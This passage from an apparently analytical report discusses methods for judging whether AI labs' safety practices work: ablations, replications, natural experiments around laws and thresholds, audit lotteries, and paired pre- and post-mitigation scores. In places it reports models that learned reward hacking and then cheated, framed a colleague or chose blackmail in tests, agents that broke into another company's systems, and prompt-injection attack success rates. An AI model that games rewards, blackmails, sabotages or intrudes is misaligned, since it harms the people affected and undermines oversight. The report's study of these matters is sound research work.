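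Latif and colleagues also followed OLMo 3 through its training. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the original model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. This fell to 3.0% after a stage in which the model learned to imitate good answers. It rose during the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended at 3.9%. These comparisons measure whole stages, so they can't show which data or which reward made the difference. OLMo's reasoning version ended higher, at 7.6%, but it also had different training data and objectives, and the researchers don't attribute the gap to reasoning. The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because it kept the weights fixed.

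### Repeating a lab's experiment

Open models also let outsiders check whether a lab's finding holds in other models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model that learned reward hacking on realistic coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They did not know the details of Anthropic's training and had no access to Claude's weights, so they used two OLMo models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models.

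They trained the models on coding tasks with loopholes and, as a control, on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat anyway. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent, and most of it appeared in two tests, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that another team, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, did produce broad misalignment in open-weight models through reinforcement learning.

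A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the effect may depend on details the lab kept private. The institute also used a stricter judge after finding that the original scoring sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment.

The institute's results also show how much training runs vary by chance. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained the smaller OLMo model twice with the same method but different random choices. One model framed the colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. A study that trains only one model with a practice and one without it could therefore find a 26-point difference even if the practice has no effect.

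This matters for their test of inoculation prompting, the practice of telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it is less likely to learn wider misbehaviour from cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy. The institute's highest rates on two tests came from runs with such prompts, but it trained only one model per prompt, so its results are weak evidence for or against the practice.

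Who can run an experiment depends mostly on what the developer has released:

| Experiment | Who can run it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a prompt, filter or reasoning mode on and off | The lab, or outsiders if they have the weights or the product offers the switch | Other safeguards may stay on unnoticed |
| Give a finished model extra training | The lab, or outsiders with open weights | The model's earlier safety training may affect the result |
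| Compare checkpoints | The lab, or outsiders if the developer publishes them | Measures everything that changed between the checkpoints |
| Train from scratch with and without a component | The lab, or outsiders with open data and enough computing power | Outsiders can afford only small models |
| Remove a component from a leading model's full training | The lab only | Very expensive |

### Learning from models that already exist

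Researchers who can't afford to train many models can compare those that others have trained. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected the documented design choices of 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. These were base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers first predicted each model's benchmark scores from its size and amount of training data alone, then added other features, such as the share of code or web pages in the data.

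The extra features reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 points. Models trained on a larger share of web text tended to score worse on that test.

Removing web text may not make a model more truthful, because developers who use less of it may also clean it better or add more question-and-answer text. A feature can improve a prediction because it indicates which kind of developer made the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that existing models mix many design choices and call for experiments that change one at a time.

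The researchers ran a few experiments themselves, training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of data. The results mostly matched the predictions. For web text, accuracy on TruthfulQA moved in the expected direction, but on a more sensitive measure the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. The larger study is therefore useful for deciding which experiments to run, but less reliable as a substitute for them.

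A safety version would need finished models, because base models have not yet had most of their safety training. It would also need a record of the practices behind each model, and the same safety tests and judge for all of them. It should test its predictions on labs it left out entirely, since a method fitted to some of a lab's models may just be detecting which lab made the others. Above all, labs would have to vary their practices between models and document the differences. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* came out, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

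### From a technique to a lab's practice

Even if experiments show convincingly that a technique works, an outsider who wants to credit a lab's practice with making its models safer still has to consider which experiments went unpublished, how the tested model differs from the released one, and whether the lab used the technique as it was used in the experiments.

Selective publication makes techniques look better than they are. Suppose a technique lowers a failure rate by 2 percentage points, and many teams test it with a standard error of 2 points. If they publish only estimates of at least 4 points, about one team in six will publish, and the published estimates will average about 5 points. Readers will then think the technique is about two and a half times as effective as it is, even if every experiment was honest. Labs have an extra reason to publish selectively, because good results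 advertise their models.

Statistical checks can help only with released results. Liu and colleagues tested whether their noisier estimates were suspiciously large and found that correcting for this did not change their main conclusions. But they point out that nobody can observe designs that developers never trained or reported.

Some researchers do publish failures. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtering by adding false information about biological threats to the training data, and found no convincing benefit. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, describes three failed attempts to train the model to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of better and worse answers. In one attempt the training statistics looked perfect, but the model's answers did not change. An analyst should trust a technique more if its developers also report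 what didn't work.

The tested model is often older or smaller than the ones people use. Anthropic's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and models in its smaller Haiku class, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at other scales. The *Deep Ignorance* models were neither trained as chatbots nor competitive with the best models of their size. The experiment can't show whether a larger model would work out some of the missing biology from what remains or resist retraining just as well as these models did.

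Other training can also change or even reverse an effect. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, extra training documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%. But after all the models received the same further training, the model trained on those documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary data. The benefit of documents about well-behaved AIs persisted: after the further training, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time when the prompt asked for good behaviour, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

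Labs may use a technique in some models and not others. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on test-like cases, but used the newer methods in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. It also improved other training data and rewards over the same period, so even a reader who accepts every ablation in *Teaching Claude Why* can't tell how much of the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 came from the paper's methods.

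Nobody can remove an organisational practice, such as a lab's whistleblowing policy or its rule about who may delay a release, from a finished model. A lab could test one part of its release process by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the reviewers find it. That would measure how well the reviewers detect faults, but not whether managers would postpone a profitable launch because of one.

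Demanding an ablation of every released model before crediting any practice would be too strict. Doctors prescribe drugs to patients who were not in the trials because several trials agree and the doctors have some idea why the drug works. Similarly, several independent ablations that agree, together with evidence that a lab uses the technique, can support a qualified claim that the technique makes the lab's models safer.

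Training on documents about well-behaved AIs is probably the best current example. At Anthropic, training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues found a large benefit in much smaller models with different documents and a different test. In both studies, the improvement survived later training. Both have the weakness of relying on fictional dilemmas and AI-written documents, and the evidence that Anthropic uses the method is the company's own statement. Still, an outsider could reasonably write: "Anthropic says it trains its models on documents about well-behaved AIs, and experiments inside and outside the company suggest that this makes models less likely to choose harmful actions in simulated dilemmas." An outsider would need evidence about Google's training and about many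 other kinds of harm to claim that Anthropic's models are safer than Google's because of this training.

*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering training data can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a small model. But if a lab says only that it filters its data, and not what it removed, an outsider can say that the practice is promising, but not that it made the lab's model safer.

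## Using laws, thresholds and chance assignment

Ablations can't test organisational practices such as a lab's whistleblowing policy. But sometimes a law, an accident or a government lottery makes some organisations change a practice while similar ones do not. This is a natural experiment, and it can avoid the main problem with comparing labs, which is that labs choose their own practices.

A natural experiment is credible if organisations did not choose whether it affected them, and if it influences the outcome only through the practice being studied. Suppose a court orders every lab whose name begins with a letter from A to M to hire outside testers. A lab's initial has nothing to do with its safety, so the labs from N to Z are a fair comparison. But if the court also orders the A to M labs to double their safety staff, better scores could come from either change.

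### Inspections drawn by lot

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Inspections lowered injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced the firms' employment or sales.

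In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) explained that inspecting workplaces chosen at random avoids two problems. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. But injury rates also tend to fall on their own after a sudden rise, which makes inspections look helpful.

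The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs. Inspectors often order employers to keep better logs, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if no more workers are hurt. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An inspection gives firms no new reason to record compensation claims. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as injury logs. When a law starts to require labs to report serious incidents, the number on record will probably rise even if the models are no more dangerous.

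Levine described the lottery as the "gold standard" of evidence, but a review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as only moderate. The inspection agency had not kept the full list of firms in the draw, so the researchers could not analyse a true experiment by comparing selected firms with unselected ones. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit, so the comparison group may include firms that were drawn and then skipped. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

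### The surgical checklist

A practice can also do well in a study and then disappoint when a government spreads it. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) followed eight hospitals around the world as they introduced a 19-item checklist. Surgical teams used it to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

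Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt checklists by making them report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

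The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out a benefit as large as the 47% fall in the first study, but not a smaller one that would still save many lives. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

How the hospitals adopted the checklist may matter more. The eight hospitals had joined a research project, and local researchers trained their teams. In Ontario, hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box without the team discussing the items. Three months may also be too short for surgeons to change their habits. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist over the same period, so other improvements could have inflated the gains in the first study.

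A government can compel the visible part of an AI lab's safety practice more easily than the part that makes models safer. Cal/OSHA's inspectors looked at the workplace itself, but a law that makes labs publish a safety framework may produce the framework and little else. Evaluating that law would then reveal little about labs that wrote a framework because they meant to use it.

### What the AI rules require

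As of December 2026, the five most promising candidates for a natural experiment in AI are these:

| Rule | Who is covered | When | Main practice it calls for | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for "systemic risk" | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | August 2025 for new models; penalties from August 2026 | Testing models and reducing severe risks | Models just below the threshold |
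| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 | Publishing and following a safety framework | Developers with less revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Hardly any, since California's law already covers the same labs |
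| Illinois's SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | A yearly independent audit | Developers that pass $500 million later |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign |

The thresholds are set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2 × 10²² operations. The European threshold is more than 400 times higher.

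The EU's law is the most likely to change the models themselves. Its duties, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, include trying to make the model misbehave and mitigating the risks found. The American state laws mostly concern documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but sets none itself. It also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, which could make a lab keep a promise it would otherwise have broken, or lead it to promise less.

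New York's law adds little for a lab that already complies with California's. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026), the main differences include New York's shorter deadline for reporting a serious incident (72 hours instead of 15 days) and its lack of whistleblower protection. Comparing labs before and after January 2027 might show whether they report incidents faster, but there is little reason to expect their models to change.

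Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require independent audits of large AI developers. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, so these are mainly audits of procedures. An auditor could approve a lab that fully followed a weak framework.

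The other 47 states are not a useful comparison group for these laws, because a lab offers the same model in every state. Economists often compare states to measure a law's effect, which works for factories because they stay in one place. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together have created a de facto national standard. Someone who tested the same chatbot in Chicago and in Houston would find no difference, however well the Illinois law worked.

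### Just above and just below a threshold

A legal threshold creates a different comparison. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is probably much like one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵, yet the EU's stricter rules presumptively cover only the first. Regression discontinuity uses this kind of threshold. The analyst plots models' failure rates against their training compute and looks for a jump at the line:

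failure rate = *a* + *b* × *D* + *c* × *x* + error

Here *x* is how far a model's compute lies above or below the threshold, usually on a logarithmic scale, and *D* is 1 above the threshold and 0 below. The slope *c* allows for safety changing gradually with model size, and the jump *b* is the estimated effect of the rules. If the trend among models below the threshold reaches a failure rate of 15% at the threshold, and the trend among models above it starts at 12%, the estimate is −3 percentage points.

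The method requires many models close to the threshold. Suppose failure rates vary between similar models with a standard deviation of 8 points. With five models on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5 points, so an effect of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 57 models on each side, and estimating the slopes as well would take several times as many. Few companies can afford to train even one model of this size.

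Far more models fall near the EU's lower threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations. But the duties added at that threshold mostly concern documentation and copyright, so a jump in safety there would be surprising.

Developers must also be unable to control precisely which side of the line they fall on. A lab knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and one that wants to avoid the EU's stricter duties can stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The labs just below the line would then be those most eager to avoid regulation. Analysts usually check for this by looking for a cluster of cases just below the threshold and a gap just above it. But outsiders would often have to estimate a model's compute, and a twofold error can put the model on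 the wrong side.

The EU's threshold also doesn't fully determine which models are covered. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* allows the Commission to designate models below it. An analyst can allow for some exceptions, but not if the Commission designates precisely the small models that behave worst, because counting those models as covered would make the rules look harmful.

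Revenue is harder to adjust than compute, and the state laws set a revenue threshold of $500 million. Developers on both sides of it must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only those above it need a framework and, in Illinois, an audit. A jump in outcomes at the threshold would therefore measure the effect of these extra duties rather than of regulation as a whole. However, the laws only cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies that can pay for that rarely have revenue close to $500 million. The laws also count affiliates' revenue, so a small lab owned by a technology giant is far above the threshold.

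Lawmakers can also move a threshold before it takes effect. New York's bill originally covered only models whose training had also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version follows California's definition. If a company persuades legislators to set a threshold just high enough to exempt it, the firms on either side will differ in political influence as well as in regulation.

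A law's start date can also serve as a threshold. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2027, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. An analyst could compare models released in July 2025 with those released in August. But a lab can gain two years by releasing a model a week earlier, and the labs that do so may be the ones with the most to fix. Labs that released models in August also faced little pressure at first, because the Commission could not impose penalties for another year. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes that year as a grace period for companies that had signed the EU's code of practice.

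Even a perfect comparison at a threshold would apply only to models near it. It could show that the EU's rules help models trained with about 10²⁵ operations, but not whether they help a leading lab's largest model. Every leading lab is above the threshold, so none can serve as the comparison for another.

### When a rule only changes the odds

Sometimes chance or a law makes a practice more likely without deciding it. An instrumental variable is something that changes whether a lab follows a practice but has no other connection with the safety of its models. Suppose a government offers free outside testing to a randomly chosen half of 60 small developers. Of those with the offer, 70% have their models tested. Of the others, 20% pay for testing themselves. The first group's models then fail 13% of the time and the second group's 15%:

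effect of testing = (13 − 15) ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = −4 points

The offer persuaded half of the developers to test, so if it lowered the group's average failure rate by 2 points, testing must have lowered the rate by 4 points for those developers. The estimate doesn't apply to developers who would have tested anyway or who would refuse a free test. Simply comparing tested models with untested ones would reintroduce selection bias, because careful developers are more likely to accept the offer.

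The same division works when a threshold has exceptions. If crossing the EU's threshold raises the share of models under the stricter rules from 10% to 90%, and failure rates drop by 2 percentage points at the threshold, the estimated effect of the rules is −2 ÷ 0.8 = −2.5 percentage points. The method still requires that the exceptions do not depend on how individual models behave.

A law could in principle be an instrument for the practice it requires. California's law would be a poor instrument for studying safety frameworks because the leading labs adopted them early. The California Legislature acknowledges in the law that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice. If the law raised the share of covered labs with a framework from 90% to 95%, the analyst would have to divide the difference in failure rates by 0.05, so a chance difference of 1 percentage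 point would become an apparent effect of 20 points.

California's law also fails the other requirement, because it can affect safety without changing whether a lab has a framework. It protects whistleblowers, requires reports of serious incidents, and forbids misleading statements about severe risks. Even if models from covered labs became clearly safer, an analyst could attribute the improvement to the law as a whole but not to the framework.

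### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might look like a better test of outside auditing. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

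In December the companies agreed that, by the end of the month, each would form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these controls should stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board reviews by the same day. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An analyst who dated external auditing from 31 December would be recording when the auditors were hired, possibly many months before anyone had audited a model.

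The companies also decided who would be affected, and one of them largely decided what the Accord would require. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive proposed the idea and circulated a draft before the meeting. A company is unlikely to draft a commitment it expects to find difficult to meet. If Meta was already planning to hire an auditor, the Accord changed nothing at Meta.

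Microsoft and Amazon are a poor comparison group for the signatories, even though they sent leaders to the same White House lunch and did not sign. They may have declined because they disliked the terms, already had similar controls or develop fewer leading models. Microsoft has also invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so what the signatories learn from their auditors may reach the two investors.

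A before-and-after comparison is no easier. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, links the Accord to a series of cybersecurity incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Labs had strong reasons to prevent another incident whether or not they signed. And if 2026 was an unusually bad year, 2027 will probably look better even if the Accord has no effect.

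Levine's testimony warned about this kind of voluntary programme. Workplaces in a federal scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs, had far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but they needed a below-average injury rate to join and stay. Levine imagines 100 average firms that adopt the scheme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the methods appear to have reduced members' injuries. The Accord has no such entry test, but a similar false impression could arise if signatories with bad audits quietly left. An analyst should therefore keep following all six original companies, including any that withdraw.

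The Accord may also spoil the later experiment in Illinois. By January 2028, when the state's audits become compulsory, the six signatories should have had outside auditors for a year. The law would then make the biggest difference to large developers that did not sign, and there may be only a few of them.

### Lotteries that regulators could run

Regulators could avoid most of these problems by building chance into their rules, and they would not have to exempt anyone. An agency with two teams of auditors can't visit twelve labs in the same week, so some labs have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to decide which.

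**Random order** is the simplest design. The agency draws lots for which labs it audits in the first half of the year and which in the second, then compares the models the two groups release before the second round of audits starts. This would identify the short-term effect of having an audit rather than waiting for one, but not the long-term effect, because every lab has been audited by the end of the year.

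With only six labs, however, even the strongest possible result would come up by chance one time in 20. Randomly choosing models instead of labs reduces this problem. If each of the six labs plans two major releases in a year, the agency can toss a coin for each lab to decide which of the two models to audit before release. That gives 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments in one year and 4,096 in two. It also allows each lab's audited models to be compared with its unaudited ones. But a lab may apply what it learns from one audit to its next model, which would make auditing look less useful than it is.

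**Randomizing audit depth** would work even if the law required an audit of every model. All models would get the basic check of documents and procedures, and a random half would also get several weeks of hands-on testing by outside experts. Comparing the two groups would show what the testing adds, which a regulator needs to know before paying for it. After release, testers who do not know which models had the deeper audit should run the same private tests on all of them. The number of faults found in the audits would be a misleading measure, since deeper audits find more faults, just as safety inspections lead to fuller injury logs.

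**Staggered start dates** suit a new duty that applies to a whole lab, such as a rule that gives the safety team power to delay a release. Suppose a regulator randomly divides twelve labs into four groups of three, and the duty starts for one group every six months. There are 369,600 ways to form the groups, so luck is much less likely to produce a convincing pattern. Comparing labs already under the duty with labs still waiting would separate the duty's effect over its first 18 months from progress across the industry. Labs in the last group may prepare early or copy the others, which would hide part of the effect.

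Postponing a useful safety rule delays its benefits, but legislators often postpone rules for everyone. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, gives all large developers until January 2028 to arrange an audit. If the state had instead drawn start dates by lot between January 2027 and January 2028, no existing large developer would have started later than it will now. The Act does stagger some start dates by accident, because a developer that passes the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. But those dates depend on how fast a company grows, and a fast-growing lab may differ from other labs in many ways.

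None of the three designs measures the effect of knowing that an audit might come. Levine notes the same limit in the Cal/OSHA study, which could not measure whether the threat of inspection made other workplaces safer. If every lab improves its models because it might be audited next, audited and unaudited models will look alike, and a successful programme will seem useless. To measure this effect, a regulator could vary the odds, for example by telling half of the labs that each release has a 10% chance of a full audit and telling the other half 50%. Comparing the two groups' models before any audit would show how much the higher odds changed the labs' behaviour.

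A lottery could also replace a sharp threshold. The European Commission can change its 10²⁵ threshold and is currently reviewing it. If it raised the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, it could keep the stricter duties for a random half of new models between the old and new thresholds for the first two years. It would draw lots only after a lab had finished training, so that no lab could plan around the result. Comparing the models with and without the stricter duties would show what the duties achieve for models of that size, including whether raising the threshold had made them less safe.

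## Disclosures that would let practices be evaluated

Regulators may never run such lotteries, but labs already have records that would make ordinary comparisons much more informative. The most useful are pre- and post-mitigation scores, which are results on the same test for the same model before and after the lab adds its safety measures. They show how the model would have scored without the practice, which an outsider can't learn by comparing two labs.

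The table ranks six disclosures by how much an outsider could infer from them about a practice's effect.

| Disclosure | Question it helps to answer | Cost or risk to the lab | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with and without safeguards | How much does this safeguard change this model's behaviour? | Extra test runs; attackers learn what the unprotected model can do | Choose an unusually bad "without" version |
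| Ablations, including those that found nothing | Does this training practice change what a model learns? | Extra training runs; competitors learn methods | Leave out the failures |
| Dated log of practice changes | Did behaviour change when the practice did? | Little money; the log may expose broken promises | Log only improvements, or merge several changes into one entry |
| One fixed private test, run on every version | Are the lab's models getting safer by a constant measure? | Repeated testing; embarrassing results | Train towards the test, or call a new model a minor update and skip it |
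| Training checkpoints for vetted researchers | At which stage of training did a behaviour appear? | Leaks or theft; staff time | Withhold the awkward checkpoints |
| Safety staff and computing power | Could money or talent explain why adopters look safer? | Competitors learn the lab's priorities | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |

Paired scores and ablations rank highest because each compares two versions of a model from the same lab. Paired scores rank above ablations because they describe a model that people use, while most ablations involve smaller or older models.

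A log of changes and a fixed test are much more useful together than separately. Suppose a lab logs that it extended its biology filter on 3 May, and a fixed test shows that the model gave dangerous answers 12% of the time on 2 May and 7% on 4 May. An outsider would need both the log and the scores to suspect that the filter caused the drop. Staff numbers come last because they only help adjust comparisons between labs, and there are too few labs for much adjustment.

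### Why paired scores need so few models

Suppose a practice improves safety scores by 5 points, and the scores of different releases vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. An analyst compares releases that had the practice with releases that did not. The analyst wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of releases needed in each group is:

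*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the effect. The false alarm rate determines the 1.96, and the power determines the 0.84. With *σ* = 10 and *δ* = 5, the formula gives about 63, and correcting for the need to estimate *σ* from the data raises this to 64.

That assumes every release is independent. If each lab contributes *m* releases whose scores correlate at *ρ*, and a lab either follows the practice for all of them or for none, the analyst has to multiply the number by:

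1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If each lab has four releases and the correlation between them is 0.5, the required sample size is multiplied by 2.5. Each group then needs about 160 releases from 40 labs. The two groups together need 80 labs, far more than the twelve that have published safety policies.

Now suppose that labs publish scores for each release with and without the practice. What matters is no longer how much releases differ from one another, but how much the improvement differs between releases. If the improvements have a standard deviation *σ_d*, the number of pairs needed is:

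*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ_d*² ÷ *δ*²

With *σ_d* = 3, this gives 2.8. That number is too low because the formula treats *σ_d* as known, which is unsafe with such a small sample. When the uncertainty in *σ_d* is included, five pairs give just under 80% power and six give more than 80%. A single busy lab could publish six pairs in a year or two, but the result would apply only to that lab.

The saving depends on how closely the two scores in a pair move together. If both have a standard deviation of 10 and they correlate at *r*, then:

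*σ_d*² = 2 × 10² × (1 − *r*)

An *r* of about 0.955 gives the *σ_d* of 3 points assumed above. If *r* were only 0.5, *σ_d* would be 10 and the analyst would need about 34 pairs, still far fewer than 128 separate releases.

### How often labs publish both scores

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that labs rarely reported results from both before and after they added safety mitigations. Their later article, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, covered seven AI systems and found detailed results from both stages only for OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without reporting results for the protected models, while Google had tested the protected Gemini 1.5 without reporting results for an unprotected version. Meta publicly described its tests for weapons risks in one sentence.

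To show what outsiders were missing, the FAR.AI team tested four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote questions as open-ended requests a would-be attacker might make, and kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe.

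| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with far more requests. With 39 requests, the standard error is about 8 points for GPT-4o and 5 for the others, so the test can't rank the other three models on compliance. It also can't measure what any lab's safeguards achieved, because the two columns come from different tests. Measuring that would require running the same requests with the safeguards on and off and using the same judge to score the responses.

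Some labs have since begun to publish such pairs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a system card, a long report on a new model's abilities and safety, that included paired results for only a few tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. But it ran its jailbreak tests only on the unprotected model. OpenAI noted that filters in the real product make jailbreaks much harder, but an outsider can't tell from those results how much harder.

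The best pairs are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. They concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Anthropic's safeguard is a set of probes that inspect this material and flag anything resembling a hidden instruction. An outside company, Gray Swan, built an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without the probes. These are the results for a stronger version of the attacker, with the models reasoning before they answered:

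| Model | Attacks that succeeded without probes | With probes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 44 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 53 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 73 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 4 points |

The probes clearly helped the first three models on this test, which no comparison of labs could have shown so directly. But the falls have a standard deviation of about 29 points, not the 3 points assumed in the power calculation, so detecting an average effect of 5 points would take more than 260 pairs. An analyst should therefore check how much real pairs vary before deciding how many are enough.

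The size of the effect also depends on how an analyst measures it. Against the weaker attacker, the probes lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 9.26% to 2.05%. That is a fall of 7 percentage points, compared with 44 against the stronger attacker, but in both cases the probes stopped about 78% of the successful attacks. In a test where the agent operated a computer's graphical interface, only two of 2,800 attacks succeeded without the probes and two with them, so the probes had almost nothing to prevent. The improvement in the first table row is also much smaller if the attacker can keep trying. With 200 attempts, the stronger attacker got through at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without the probes and in 36 with them.

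One safeguard can also obscure the effect of another. When a separate filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, so the 9.26% figure mostly reflects that model rather than Fable 5.1's training. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but it may not be that robust in general, because the filter decided which requests it answered.

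Gringras proposes a scorecard that gives a model's safety rate for every combination of benchmark and deployment setting. Testing every combination of five safeguards would take 32 runs of each benchmark. A lab could instead publish seven: one with every safeguard on, one with every safeguard off, and five with a single safeguard off. The run with every safeguard off matters because safeguards overlap. If two filters block the same attack, removing only one changes nothing, so both will look useless in the runs that remove one safeguard at a time.

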